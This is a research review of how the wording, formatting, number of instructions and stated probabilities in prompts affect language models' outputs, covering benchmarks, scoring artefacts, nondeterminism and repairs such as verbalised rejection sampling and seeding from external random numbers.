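LiveCodeBench prompts survive the changes so well because they are redundant. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. An altered version omits "distinct positive". The remaining description alone has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low. But the prompt still includes the example that n = 5 and k = 4 give 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. This rules out negative numbers. It also rules out repeats, since five ones would add up to only 5.

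This largely reconciles the results with those of Yang and colleagues, whose prompts usually stated each requirement only once. Many of the altered LiveCodeBench prompts are also not underspecified in the sense that matters to a user, because the removed information still appears elsewhere in the text.

To explain the improvements, Akli and colleagues compared the failed and successful programs by hand. In one problem, a traveller must find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network with no loops. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of the longest path between two cities. In the example, the roads total 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The model instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹, the model produced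 the correct method.

That limit does not affect which formula is right. Akli and colleagues suggest that it resembled text from other problems and triggered a memorised shortcut. They used the same kind of explanation to sort the 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a constraint was removed. They concluded that the constraint had led the model to write code for the wrong input format in 21 of these problems and to choose the wrong algorithm in 19. Changing the vocabulary seemed to help with other problems. A model solved a puzzle about exchanging currencies when "resources" replaced the financial terms, perhaps because those terms had led it to work backwards.

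These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, and they describe the study as exploratory. They also cite 47 LiveCodeBench cases in which at least two models improved and none got worse as evidence that the original wording misled models. Much of this could be coincidence. When a constraint was removed, 27 problems improved in two or more models, but about 31 would have done so if each model's improvements had been spread randomly over the problems. The evidence from making the wording vaguer is stronger, since 15 problems improved in three or more models, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

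The study gives little reason to delete requirements to get better code. Even on LiveCodeBench, removing a constraint broke more solutions than it fixed. For GPT-5 mini, it broke 105 and fixed 65. But the study does show that a true sentence that looks relevant can make a model's output worse, which would not happen with a formal specification and a correct checker.

### When all the samples agree on the wrong reading

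Running a prompt several times and comparing the outputs can miss an ambiguity, because the outputs often agree on a reading the writer did not intend. Richter and Papadakis (2026) report this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. Several tools for finding ambiguous programming tasks rely on such comparisons, assuming that if a task has two readings, some outputs will follow one and some the other.

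In one example, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. For the list 3, 7.5, "kettle", the programs would return 7.5 instead of 3. Both readings are reasonable, but repeated sampling revealed only one of them.

Richter and Papadakis call this "semantic collapse". They detect it as follows:

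1. Sample programs from the model one at a time, normally up to ten, at a temperature of 0.8.
2. Run them on the same test inputs, and treat two programs as equivalent if they always give the same outputs.
3. If a program behaves differently from the earlier ones, stop, because the model has produced more than one interpretation.
4. If all ten behave alike, record a collapse. The collapse is detrimental if the shared behaviour fails the original tests.

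They applied this procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. Their main test used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection, in their original form and in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On average, the programs disagreed more when the text was flawed, which is the pattern the tools rely on. But in 50% to 73% of the flawed tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs still behaved alike. In 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, all ten behaved alike and were wrong, compared with roughly 10% of the original tasks.

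The effect was weaker where prompts contained worked examples. Richter and Papadakis reused Akli and colleagues' altered problems, and on LiveCodeBench the alterations did not increase detrimental collapse. The rate was already 18% to 32% on the original problems. These are difficult competition problems, so many of the shared errors may reflect a lack of ability rather than a misreading. The MBPP results are better evidence about ambiguity, although "wrong" there means only that the programs differ from what the original author wanted.

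Part of the problem is that ten samples are too few. If all the other readings together have probability ε, the chance that k samples miss them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below δ, one needs

k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

rounded up. This is the same calculation as Yang and colleagues' formula, applied to samples of one prompt instead of different inputs. With δ = 0.05, ten matching samples rule out only alternatives with a combined probability above about 26%. Ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of that at $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample each.

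More samples can't solve the problem completely, because they come from the model's distribution, which may give the writer's reading a probability close to zero even if the text allows it. Suppose the shop's owner sends the message about the leaking kettle ten times and gets ten refusals. She can conclude that the assistant usually treats "rarely offer refunds" as a reason to refuse, but not that the sentence is clear. She meant only that the assistant shouldn't bring refunds up, and none of the ten replies reflects that reading.

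A tool that asks the user a question only when samples disagree has the same weakness. In a simulation with GPT-4.1 mini, such a tool would have returned a wrong program without asking anything in 23% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks. Newer agents that can decide when to ask may also fail to ask. In one of the simulated environments in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), there were 62 episodes that GPT-5.6 Sol completed with the full task description but failed with a damaged one. It could have asked for the missing information, but it asked nothing in 59 of them.

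## Experiments that change the wording or number of instructions

If two formal specifications are logically equivalent, any program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. For example, a shop could require that every refund either be at most £50 or have a manager's approval. It could instead require that every refund above £50 have a manager's approval. Written as formulas, the two rules permit the same refunds, so an engineer can replace one with the other without retesting.

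Prompts come with no such guarantee. The shop's owner might replace "Be brief, rarely offer refunds, be polite" with "Keep replies short and courteous, and seldom offer refunds". Most people would say the two mean the same thing, but the model receives different tokens, so it may give different probabilities to every reply. Researchers have measured how much such rewording matters. They have also added more and more instructions to a single prompt to find out when models start failing to follow some.

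### Formatting in the models of 2023

The best-known early measurement changed the layout of prompts but not the words. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels ("Passage:" or "PASSAGE:") and the way options are numbered.

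The researchers took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drew ten layouts at random for each, and showed the models one or five worked examples in that layout. The spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts had a median of 7.5 percentage points and a maximum of 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. A layout that worked well for one model could work badly for another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, another layout reversed their ranking by at least two points about 14% of the time.

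*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for paraphrased prompts. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model had higher average accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points compared with 13.3.

The spread is a poor measure of the effect of a typical change of layout, because it compares extremes and grows with the number of layouts tried. The main scoring method could also magnify small effects, because it took the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the right option has a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one has 0.49, a shift of 0.02 from the first to the second makes the answer wrong.

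### How much of the sensitivity came from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that scoring methods produced much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, where these existed, and with a model judge that decided whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

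Gemma-2's measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the judged range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart, so the range was probably 1.7.) Using the judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

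Two checks suggest that the judge was not simply lenient. On a mathematics benchmark whose usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, the models appeared about equally stable whether the program or the judge scored them. Human annotators read the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's.

However, those human verdicts show a limit of the argument. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all correct or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues took as evidence that templates hardly matter. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others, and this share rose to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy barely changes because the gains and losses cancel out, but whether a customer gets a correct reply to one of these questions still depends on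 the template.

Whether a misplaced or reworded answer counts as an error also depends on who or what reads it. Suppose the shop's payment software looks for the word REFUND on the first line of the assistant's output. If a new template leads the model to write "The customer should get her money back", a judge would accept the answer, but the software wouldn't issue the refund.

### Rewording prompts for recent models

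In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each type.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
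| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical alteration does less harm. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the language, making them unusually easy to read.

Romanou and colleagues also report that altered prompts account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance, which sounds larger than it may be. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p the average over all questions. The total variance of a right-or-wrong result splits into two parts:

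p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is the variance they attribute to prompts. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, and answers the other two correctly half the time. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the part attributed to prompts is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Prompts then account for about half the variance, although they affect only two of the 100 questions.

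Other tests of recent models give mixed results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test with no added prompt, an expert persona, or a fixed answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, it ruled out differences of more than two points in every comparison, but these models scored 97% to 99%, which left little room for variation. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 in thinking mode by 14.7 points. Typing errors are a harsher test than paraphrases because they can damage the information in a question as well as its wording.

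A faithful paraphrase seems to change leading models' average accuracy by almost nothing to about six points, and typing errors usually change it by more.

Stricter measures require a model to succeed on every version of a prompt. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote ten related versions of each of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but followed all ten versions for only about 78% of them. Some versions changed the instruction itself, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", so this is not purely a test of wording.

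Requiring ten successes also lowers the score even if wording has no effect. If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). It actually scored higher because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports results for newer models on questions that people find easy. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on average, but 73.7% when it had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. The lower score reflects both chance variation and changes to the question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

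All these benchmarks have known correct answers, but ordinary prompts do not. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a refund for the leaking kettle under the original prompt and grants one under the paraphrase. The owner learns that the wording matters, but only she can settle what "rarely offer refunds" was supposed to mean. If the assistant refuses under both prompts, both replies may still be wrong, just as Richter and Papadakis found that ten matching programs could share the same misreading.

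### From ten instructions to thousands

Yang and colleagues' prompts contained at most 19 requirements. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 500 with a benchmark called IFScale. The model has to write a business report, and each instruction names one word that the report must include. A program searches the report for the exact words. The researchers tested 20 models with five lists of instructions at each length, and asked again when a model refused or produced an incoherent report or a bare list of words. The table shows the percentage of required words that six of the models included.

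| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same reports after excluding the 52 in which the model had pasted in the list, and found almost the same range at 500 words.

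Multiplying the percentages by the length of the list gives the number of words each model included. Llama 4 Scout included about 27 words from a list of 50, 27 from a list of 100, 23 from 250 and 34 from 500. It seems to have had a roughly fixed capacity, so each further instruction mostly displaced another. For o3, the number still rose from about 245 to 314 when the list grew from 250 words to 500.

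This test soon became too easy. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated it with three of the original models, and got results within about ten points of the earlier ones at 500 words. Newer models included every word at that length, so the company extended the lists:

- **GPT-5.5** included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. With very long lists, it sometimes stopped partway and explained that the task was impractical.
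- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** also did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it used up its output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** included about half the words at 5,000. It also refused many requests, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", until Arize removed such words.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro** began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

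Arize sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and some of its results rest on few runs, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total. Still, the improvement is too large for the small number of runs to explain. Arize concludes that long, detailed prompts are now practical, but acknowledges that including the requested words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

How well a model follows one instruction seems to be a poor predictor of how well it follows many. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* combined up to 12 rules from 36 types, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5 again did best of the 15 models, but met only 79.8% of the individual rules. With seven rules, fewer than half of its responses met them all. Most of the other models fell below half with two or three rules.

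Averaged over the models, the pass rate for a single rule among k rules closely followed

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

This gives about 41% for eight rules. The chance of meeting every rule falls much faster, because failures are nearly independent and the individual chances multiply. A model that meets each rule 90% of the time will meet seven at once only about 48% of the time. (The average over all models can't be multiplied in this way. The eighth power of 41% is under 0.1%, while 5.7% of responses met all eight rules, presumably because the strongest models produced most of them.)

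Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used prompts with 10 to 160 rules, five of them about length and structure and the rest about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of responses with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. A small decline in compliance with each rule is enough to cause this steep drop. If the rules were equally hard and independent, the rate of meeting any single rule would have fallen only from 98.6% with 20 rules to 96.5% with 40.

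Eliav also presented the rules as a Markdown list, plain text, prose or a table, and the layout mattered far less than the number of rules. Markdown and plain text usually differed by no more than about two points. Gemini Flash was the exception, as its compliance with the 40 rules was 18 points lower when they were in prose instead of plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

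A single figure for how many instructions a model can follow is misleading unless the kind of instruction is stated. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) estimated this figure for GPT-4o mini using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about half as many when every word had to change.

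The choice of scorer matters here too, but in the opposite direction from Hua and colleagues' results. Kutomanov cites *When Instructions Multiply*, in which Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions at once. With ten instructions, a model judge counted 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program that checked each instruction counted 21.3%. A model judge can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but it may miss a broken instruction when it has many to check.

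### Which instructions models drop

Jaroslawicz and colleagues counted missing words separately from words that appeared in another form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Both break the instructions, since the prompt asked for the exact word. As the lists grew, missing words became much more common than altered ones. At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it altered, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out about seven.

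The type of rule also matters. In the experiment with up to 12 mixed rules, each added rule lowered compliance with rules about structure twice as much as it lowered compliance with rules about words. Compliance fell most for rules that a model must track throughout the text. The instruction to include a given word, which IFScale relies on, was among the least affected.

*Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents. Rules that went against a model's usual habits had a pass rate 5.8 points below the average for all rules, and they fell below the average in every model. This is a problem for people writing prompts, because they hardly need to state a rule that the model already follows by habit.

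The evidence on order is weaker. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the rate in the first third, so a ratio above 1 means that models favoured earlier instructions. The ratio was highest for lists of around 150 to 200 words and fell to between 1.0 and 1.8 at 500. The ratios for shorter lists are unreliable. At 100 words, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 0.51 without reasoning and 3.33 with it, but each figure is based on fewer than 30 missed words.

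*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect from an instruction's position in a list of ten. Position also made almost no difference in the experiment with mixed rules. Kutomanov also cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 favoured words early in a list and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Putting the most important instructions first may therefore help with some models and long lists, but the benefit is uncertain.

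### Identical prompts at temperature zero

Outputs can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines concluded that the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their parts of a sum is not the main cause of varying results, though engineers commonly blamed it. As Willison (2025) noted in a summary of the work, a model's computation usually contains no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first.

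The order changes mainly because the server's batch size changes. The owner's test message might share a batch with three other requests at night and with sixty at noon. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, the change may reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

To fix this, Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 outputs then matched. Such routines need about 34% more compute, which may be why they are not standard.

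This kind of variation comes from the computation, so it would also affect a prompt written entirely in formal notation, and no rewording could remove it. The repair makes the reply to each prompt reproducible but does not address sensitivity to wording, so two paraphrases can still produce different replies.

Tests of wording have to account for both this variation and the randomness of sampling. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they treat their estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper limit. To separate the effect of wording from sampling randomness, an experimenter has to repeat each version and check whether results differ more between wordings than between repetitions of the same wording. Suppose the owner tries each of two versions of her prompt in 20 conversations, and the assistant gives three refunds with one and six with the other. Chance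 could easily produce that gap. If the same rates held over 500 conversations per version, giving 75 and 150 refunds, chance would be very unlikely to produce the difference.

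## Experiments that ask a model to follow stated probabilities

The shop's owner may sometimes want the assistant to behave randomly. To compare two apologies for late deliveries, for example, she might write "Use apology A in 70% of conversations and apology B in the other 30%". This instruction is precise, but like a limit on how often to offer refunds, it applies to the assistant's behaviour across all conversations. The assistant handles each conversation without a record of the others, so it can comply only if it gives A a probability of about 0.7 each time.

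Wang and colleagues used a computer to search for prompts that would induce a chosen distribution. Other researchers have stated the distribution in the prompt and counted the answers.

### A 70/30 split in 200 calls

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent GPT-4o several such requests, each 200 times, in separate calls at temperature 1.

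| Request | Answers from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A in 100% of calls |
| A 30%, B 70% | B in 100% |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option in 98% |
| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in 100% |
| 1 to 5, all equally often | One number in 94% |
| Always 5 | 5 in 100% |

A perfect sampler would usually give A in 64% to 76% of 200 calls, so chance can't explain these results. The instruction did affect the model's answer, which changed from A to B when the percentages were swapped. In the fourth request, the model followed "never 2, 3 or 4" but not "equally often".

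Requests for random numbers produced similar results. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52% of calls.

### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

Jang and colleagues measured the errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and for distributions P and Q it equals

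TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A model that always answers A when the target is 70/30 has a distance of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Over five targets, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. Seven changes to the prompt brought this down to 0.43 at best. They included telling the model about its bias, showing it 20 correctly distributed examples, and asking it to reason step by step. The distance fell to 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single call, either by writing out the probabilities or by listing 20 answers in the right proportions. In the first case, an ordinary program then drew 200 answers from those probabilities. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.03 in 200 draws.

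This contrast is less surprising given that the prompt stated the probabilities and the model only had to copy them. The lists also weren't random samples, since the ten lists for each target had nearly the same order. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one answer, the original failure returned.

A test with opinion surveys is more informative because the prompts did not state the answer. Researchers sometimes use models to simulate survey respondents by describing a person and asking how that person would answer. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, with 100 descriptions for each question. The simulated answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking GPT-4o directly for the distribution of answers in the population reduced this to 0.22, which is still a substantial error.

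### Why a higher temperature does not help

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it does not fix the problem because the gap between the model's raw scores is too large. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its raw score. If A scores g higher than B, the odds in favour of A are therefore e^(g/T) to 1.

For the 70/30 request, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o. Without the instruction about percentages the gap was only 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model more certain of A. The effect of temperature follows from the formula:

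- At T = 1, the odds are e^14.75 to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1.
- At T = 2, the highest setting that the service accepts, they are about 1,600 to 1.
- To get odds of 7 to 3, T has to be 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17.

At a temperature of 17, the model would hardly ever produce either answer. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each score 50 less than A. At a temperature of 1, they have practically no chance of being produced. At 17, each is about 5% as likely as A, and together they are thousands of times as likely as A. The right temperature also depends on the target, and for a target with five options it would have been at least 56.

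Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tried temperatures of up to 10 on models they ran on their own computers. The answers still failed statistical tests, and more of them were unreadable. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models would reject such a setting.

### What instruction tuning changes

Much of the problem seems to arise when developers train a model to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three small models before and after this training, using five targets. The table gives the average total variation distance.

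| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the original models needed three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones got none. To remove this difference, the researchers held the prompt fixed, scaled the change that tuning had made to each of Qwen's weights, and added the result to the original model. The distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%.

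Additional training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen with much more training on text other than instructions had a distance of only 0.17. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after every stage, the distance grew at each stage of instruction training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo 3 changed in the same direction. When asked for a random digit, its reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while the original model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%.

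One possible cause is that developers often reward a model for each answer separately. If answer A gets a reward of 1 and answer B gets 0.9, a model that gives A with probability p and B otherwise gets an average reward of 0.9 + 0.1p. This is highest at p = 1, so even a slightly higher reward for A pushes the model towards always giving A. But this can't be the only cause, because Mistral's developers describe tuning it on example answers, without such rewards.

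The problem also exists without instruction tuning, since all three original models did badly on both targets with five options. On a 70/30 target, the tuned Llama model did better than the original, with a distance of 0.02 instead of 0.15.

### Results for newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models in the before-and-after comparison have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues repeated part of their work on newer models. GPT-5.4 came fairly close on the 70/30 request, returning the more likely option in 77% of calls, but it returned one option in 95% of calls when the target was 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to the 70/30 request every time, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it returned 47 in all 200 calls.

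Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each distribution. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed on only one. With so many calls, the test can detect small errors, but most of the errors were large. For a 70/30 choice, eight models missed the target by about 30 percentage points, the same error as always giving the more likely answer.

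*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark of 448 tasks, some of which only describe a random process or give its code. A model's score is the percentage of tasks on which a lenient statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from the true distribution. A perfect sampler would score 100%, but no model exceeded 40%. GPT-5.4 scored 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5%, both below a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters. The main tests had reasoning switched off, and switching it on helped somewhat.

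These failures can matter in practice. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for medical quiz questions with the correct answer placed at random, the answer was B in 47% of the questions and D in 5.5%. Gu and colleagues gave three Gemini models a security task in which an agent has to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the agent's habits will choose the server it inspects least, so the attack succeeds with probability

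1 − (the lowest of the four inspection probabilities)

Inspecting each server with equal probability limits an attacker's best success rate to 75%, and no other policy does better. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and server D in 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did equally badly.

No comparable test of GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 seems to have appeared. The differences between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 make it hard to predict how the two newer models would do.

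### Repairs that keep the choice inside the model

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted a standard statistical method, rejection sampling, so that a model can carry out part of it in words. They call the result verbalised rejection sampling. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary program flips a fair coin and proposes A or B.
2. The prompt tells the model the target, the coin's probabilities and the proposal, and asks whether to accept.
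3. The model should accept every A, and accept B with probability 3/7, or about 43%.
4. After a rejection, the program flips the coin again.

A fair coin proposes A and B equally often, so accepting proposals of B at 3/7 the rate of A gives the required 7 to 3 ratio of A to B. In general, if P is the target distribution and Q is the proposal distribution, the model should accept a proposal x with probability P(x) / (M · Q(x)), where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

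Step 3 still requires a random choice, which models make badly, but an error there changes the result less. If the model accepts B only 30% of the time instead of 43%, A's share becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 77%, instead of 70%. The same 13-point error in a direct choice would make it 83%.

Xiao and colleagues tried 101 target probabilities. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6, and in most tests of three other models it fell by more than half. Some of the benefit came from the wording of the prompt. When the proposal was always the same, so that the coin played no part, the error still fell to 12 points. This happened because the model often miscalculated the acceptance probability. When the prompt corrected the calculation, the error rose back to 18 points.

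The method works only if the model's decisions vary at least a little. If the model always rejects B, every answer is A, and if it always accepts B, the split is 50/50. The method also requires a program that can flip a coin, and that program could choose between A and B without the model.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) replace the coin with a random string that the prompt tells the model to write. The model then calculates its choice from the string, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after a division. Biases in single characters largely cancel out. If each character independently has an odd code with probability 0.6, the sum of ten codes is odd with a probability within one in ten million of one half. On a choice between two options with unequal probabilities, the method reduced the error, measured by a quantity similar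 to total variation distance, by 92% for GPT-4o and 98% for DeepSeek-R1.

A long string seems essential. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a single number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. Its numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. The string method would fail in the same way if a model kept writing the same string. It also puts the string into the output, so the shop's software would have to remove it before the customer saw the reply.

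### Training a model to match stated probabilities

Another option is to change the model's weights. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did this with a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The obvious score is how closely the whole group matches the target. But the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If all the answers have the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues therefore score each answer x separately:

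score = 2 × (target probability of x − share of the other answers that are x)

Suppose the target is 70% A, and a group of 64 answers contains 58 As and 6 Bs. For each A, 57 of the other 63 answers are also A, so its score is 2 × (0.7 − 0.905) = −0.41. For each B, the score is 2 × (0.3 − 0.079) = 0.44. Training therefore makes B more likely, and this effect weakens as the shares approach 70% A and 30% B.

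The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on coin flips and four other families of distributions. They measured its excess error, which is its total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. Excluding one family that they reported separately, training reduced excess error by 79% on the training targets and by 67% on targets from the same families with new parameters. On families not used in training, it reduced excess error by 36%. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed, whereas a simpler training method lowered the instruction-following score by 23 percentage points.

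Rare outcomes remained a problem. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 68% to 4%, still eight times too high. The scoring method also implies that training can't start from a complete collapse. If all 64 answers are A, they all have the same score, and the differences from the average are again zero. With GPT-4o's odds of 2.5 million to 1, this would happen in practically every group.

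The small Qwen model's results also cast doubt on whether asking for a description works in general. The model could usually name the right type of distribution and its parameters, but the individual probabilities it wrote out were about as wrong as its samples.

### Leaving the draw to a program

The most dependable fix is to make the choice with an ordinary random-number generator. The shop's software could draw a number before each conversation and insert either "Use apology A" or "Use apology B" into the prompt. The split would then be right with any model, and the assistant would only have to follow a simple instruction.

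The software can also pass the random number itself to the model. Gu and colleagues included a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and models of moderate size reliably converted it into a choice of colour or a draw from a bell curve. This works because the conversion has a single correct result, so the model doesn't have to produce any randomness.

Letting the model write and run its own random-number code is riskier. When Gemini models did this, the results were not random, apparently because the environment that ran the code started from the same state each time. Gu and colleagues then told the models to set the starting state (the seed) from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could also produce similar numbers. The shop would therefore do better to draw the number in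 software it controls.

### Rules that should almost never fail

More often, the owner wants no variation. When she wants the assistant to get approval for every refund above £50, a tendency to give the same answer every time is an advantage. GPT-4o obeyed "always 5" in all 200 calls, but a model that fails 1% of the time would have a 13% chance of doing the same (0.99²⁰⁰).

A probabilistic specification states how often a system may break a rule, for example "The assistant fails to get approval at most once in 1,000 uses". This is a tolerance for error, so an assistant that never fails also meets it.

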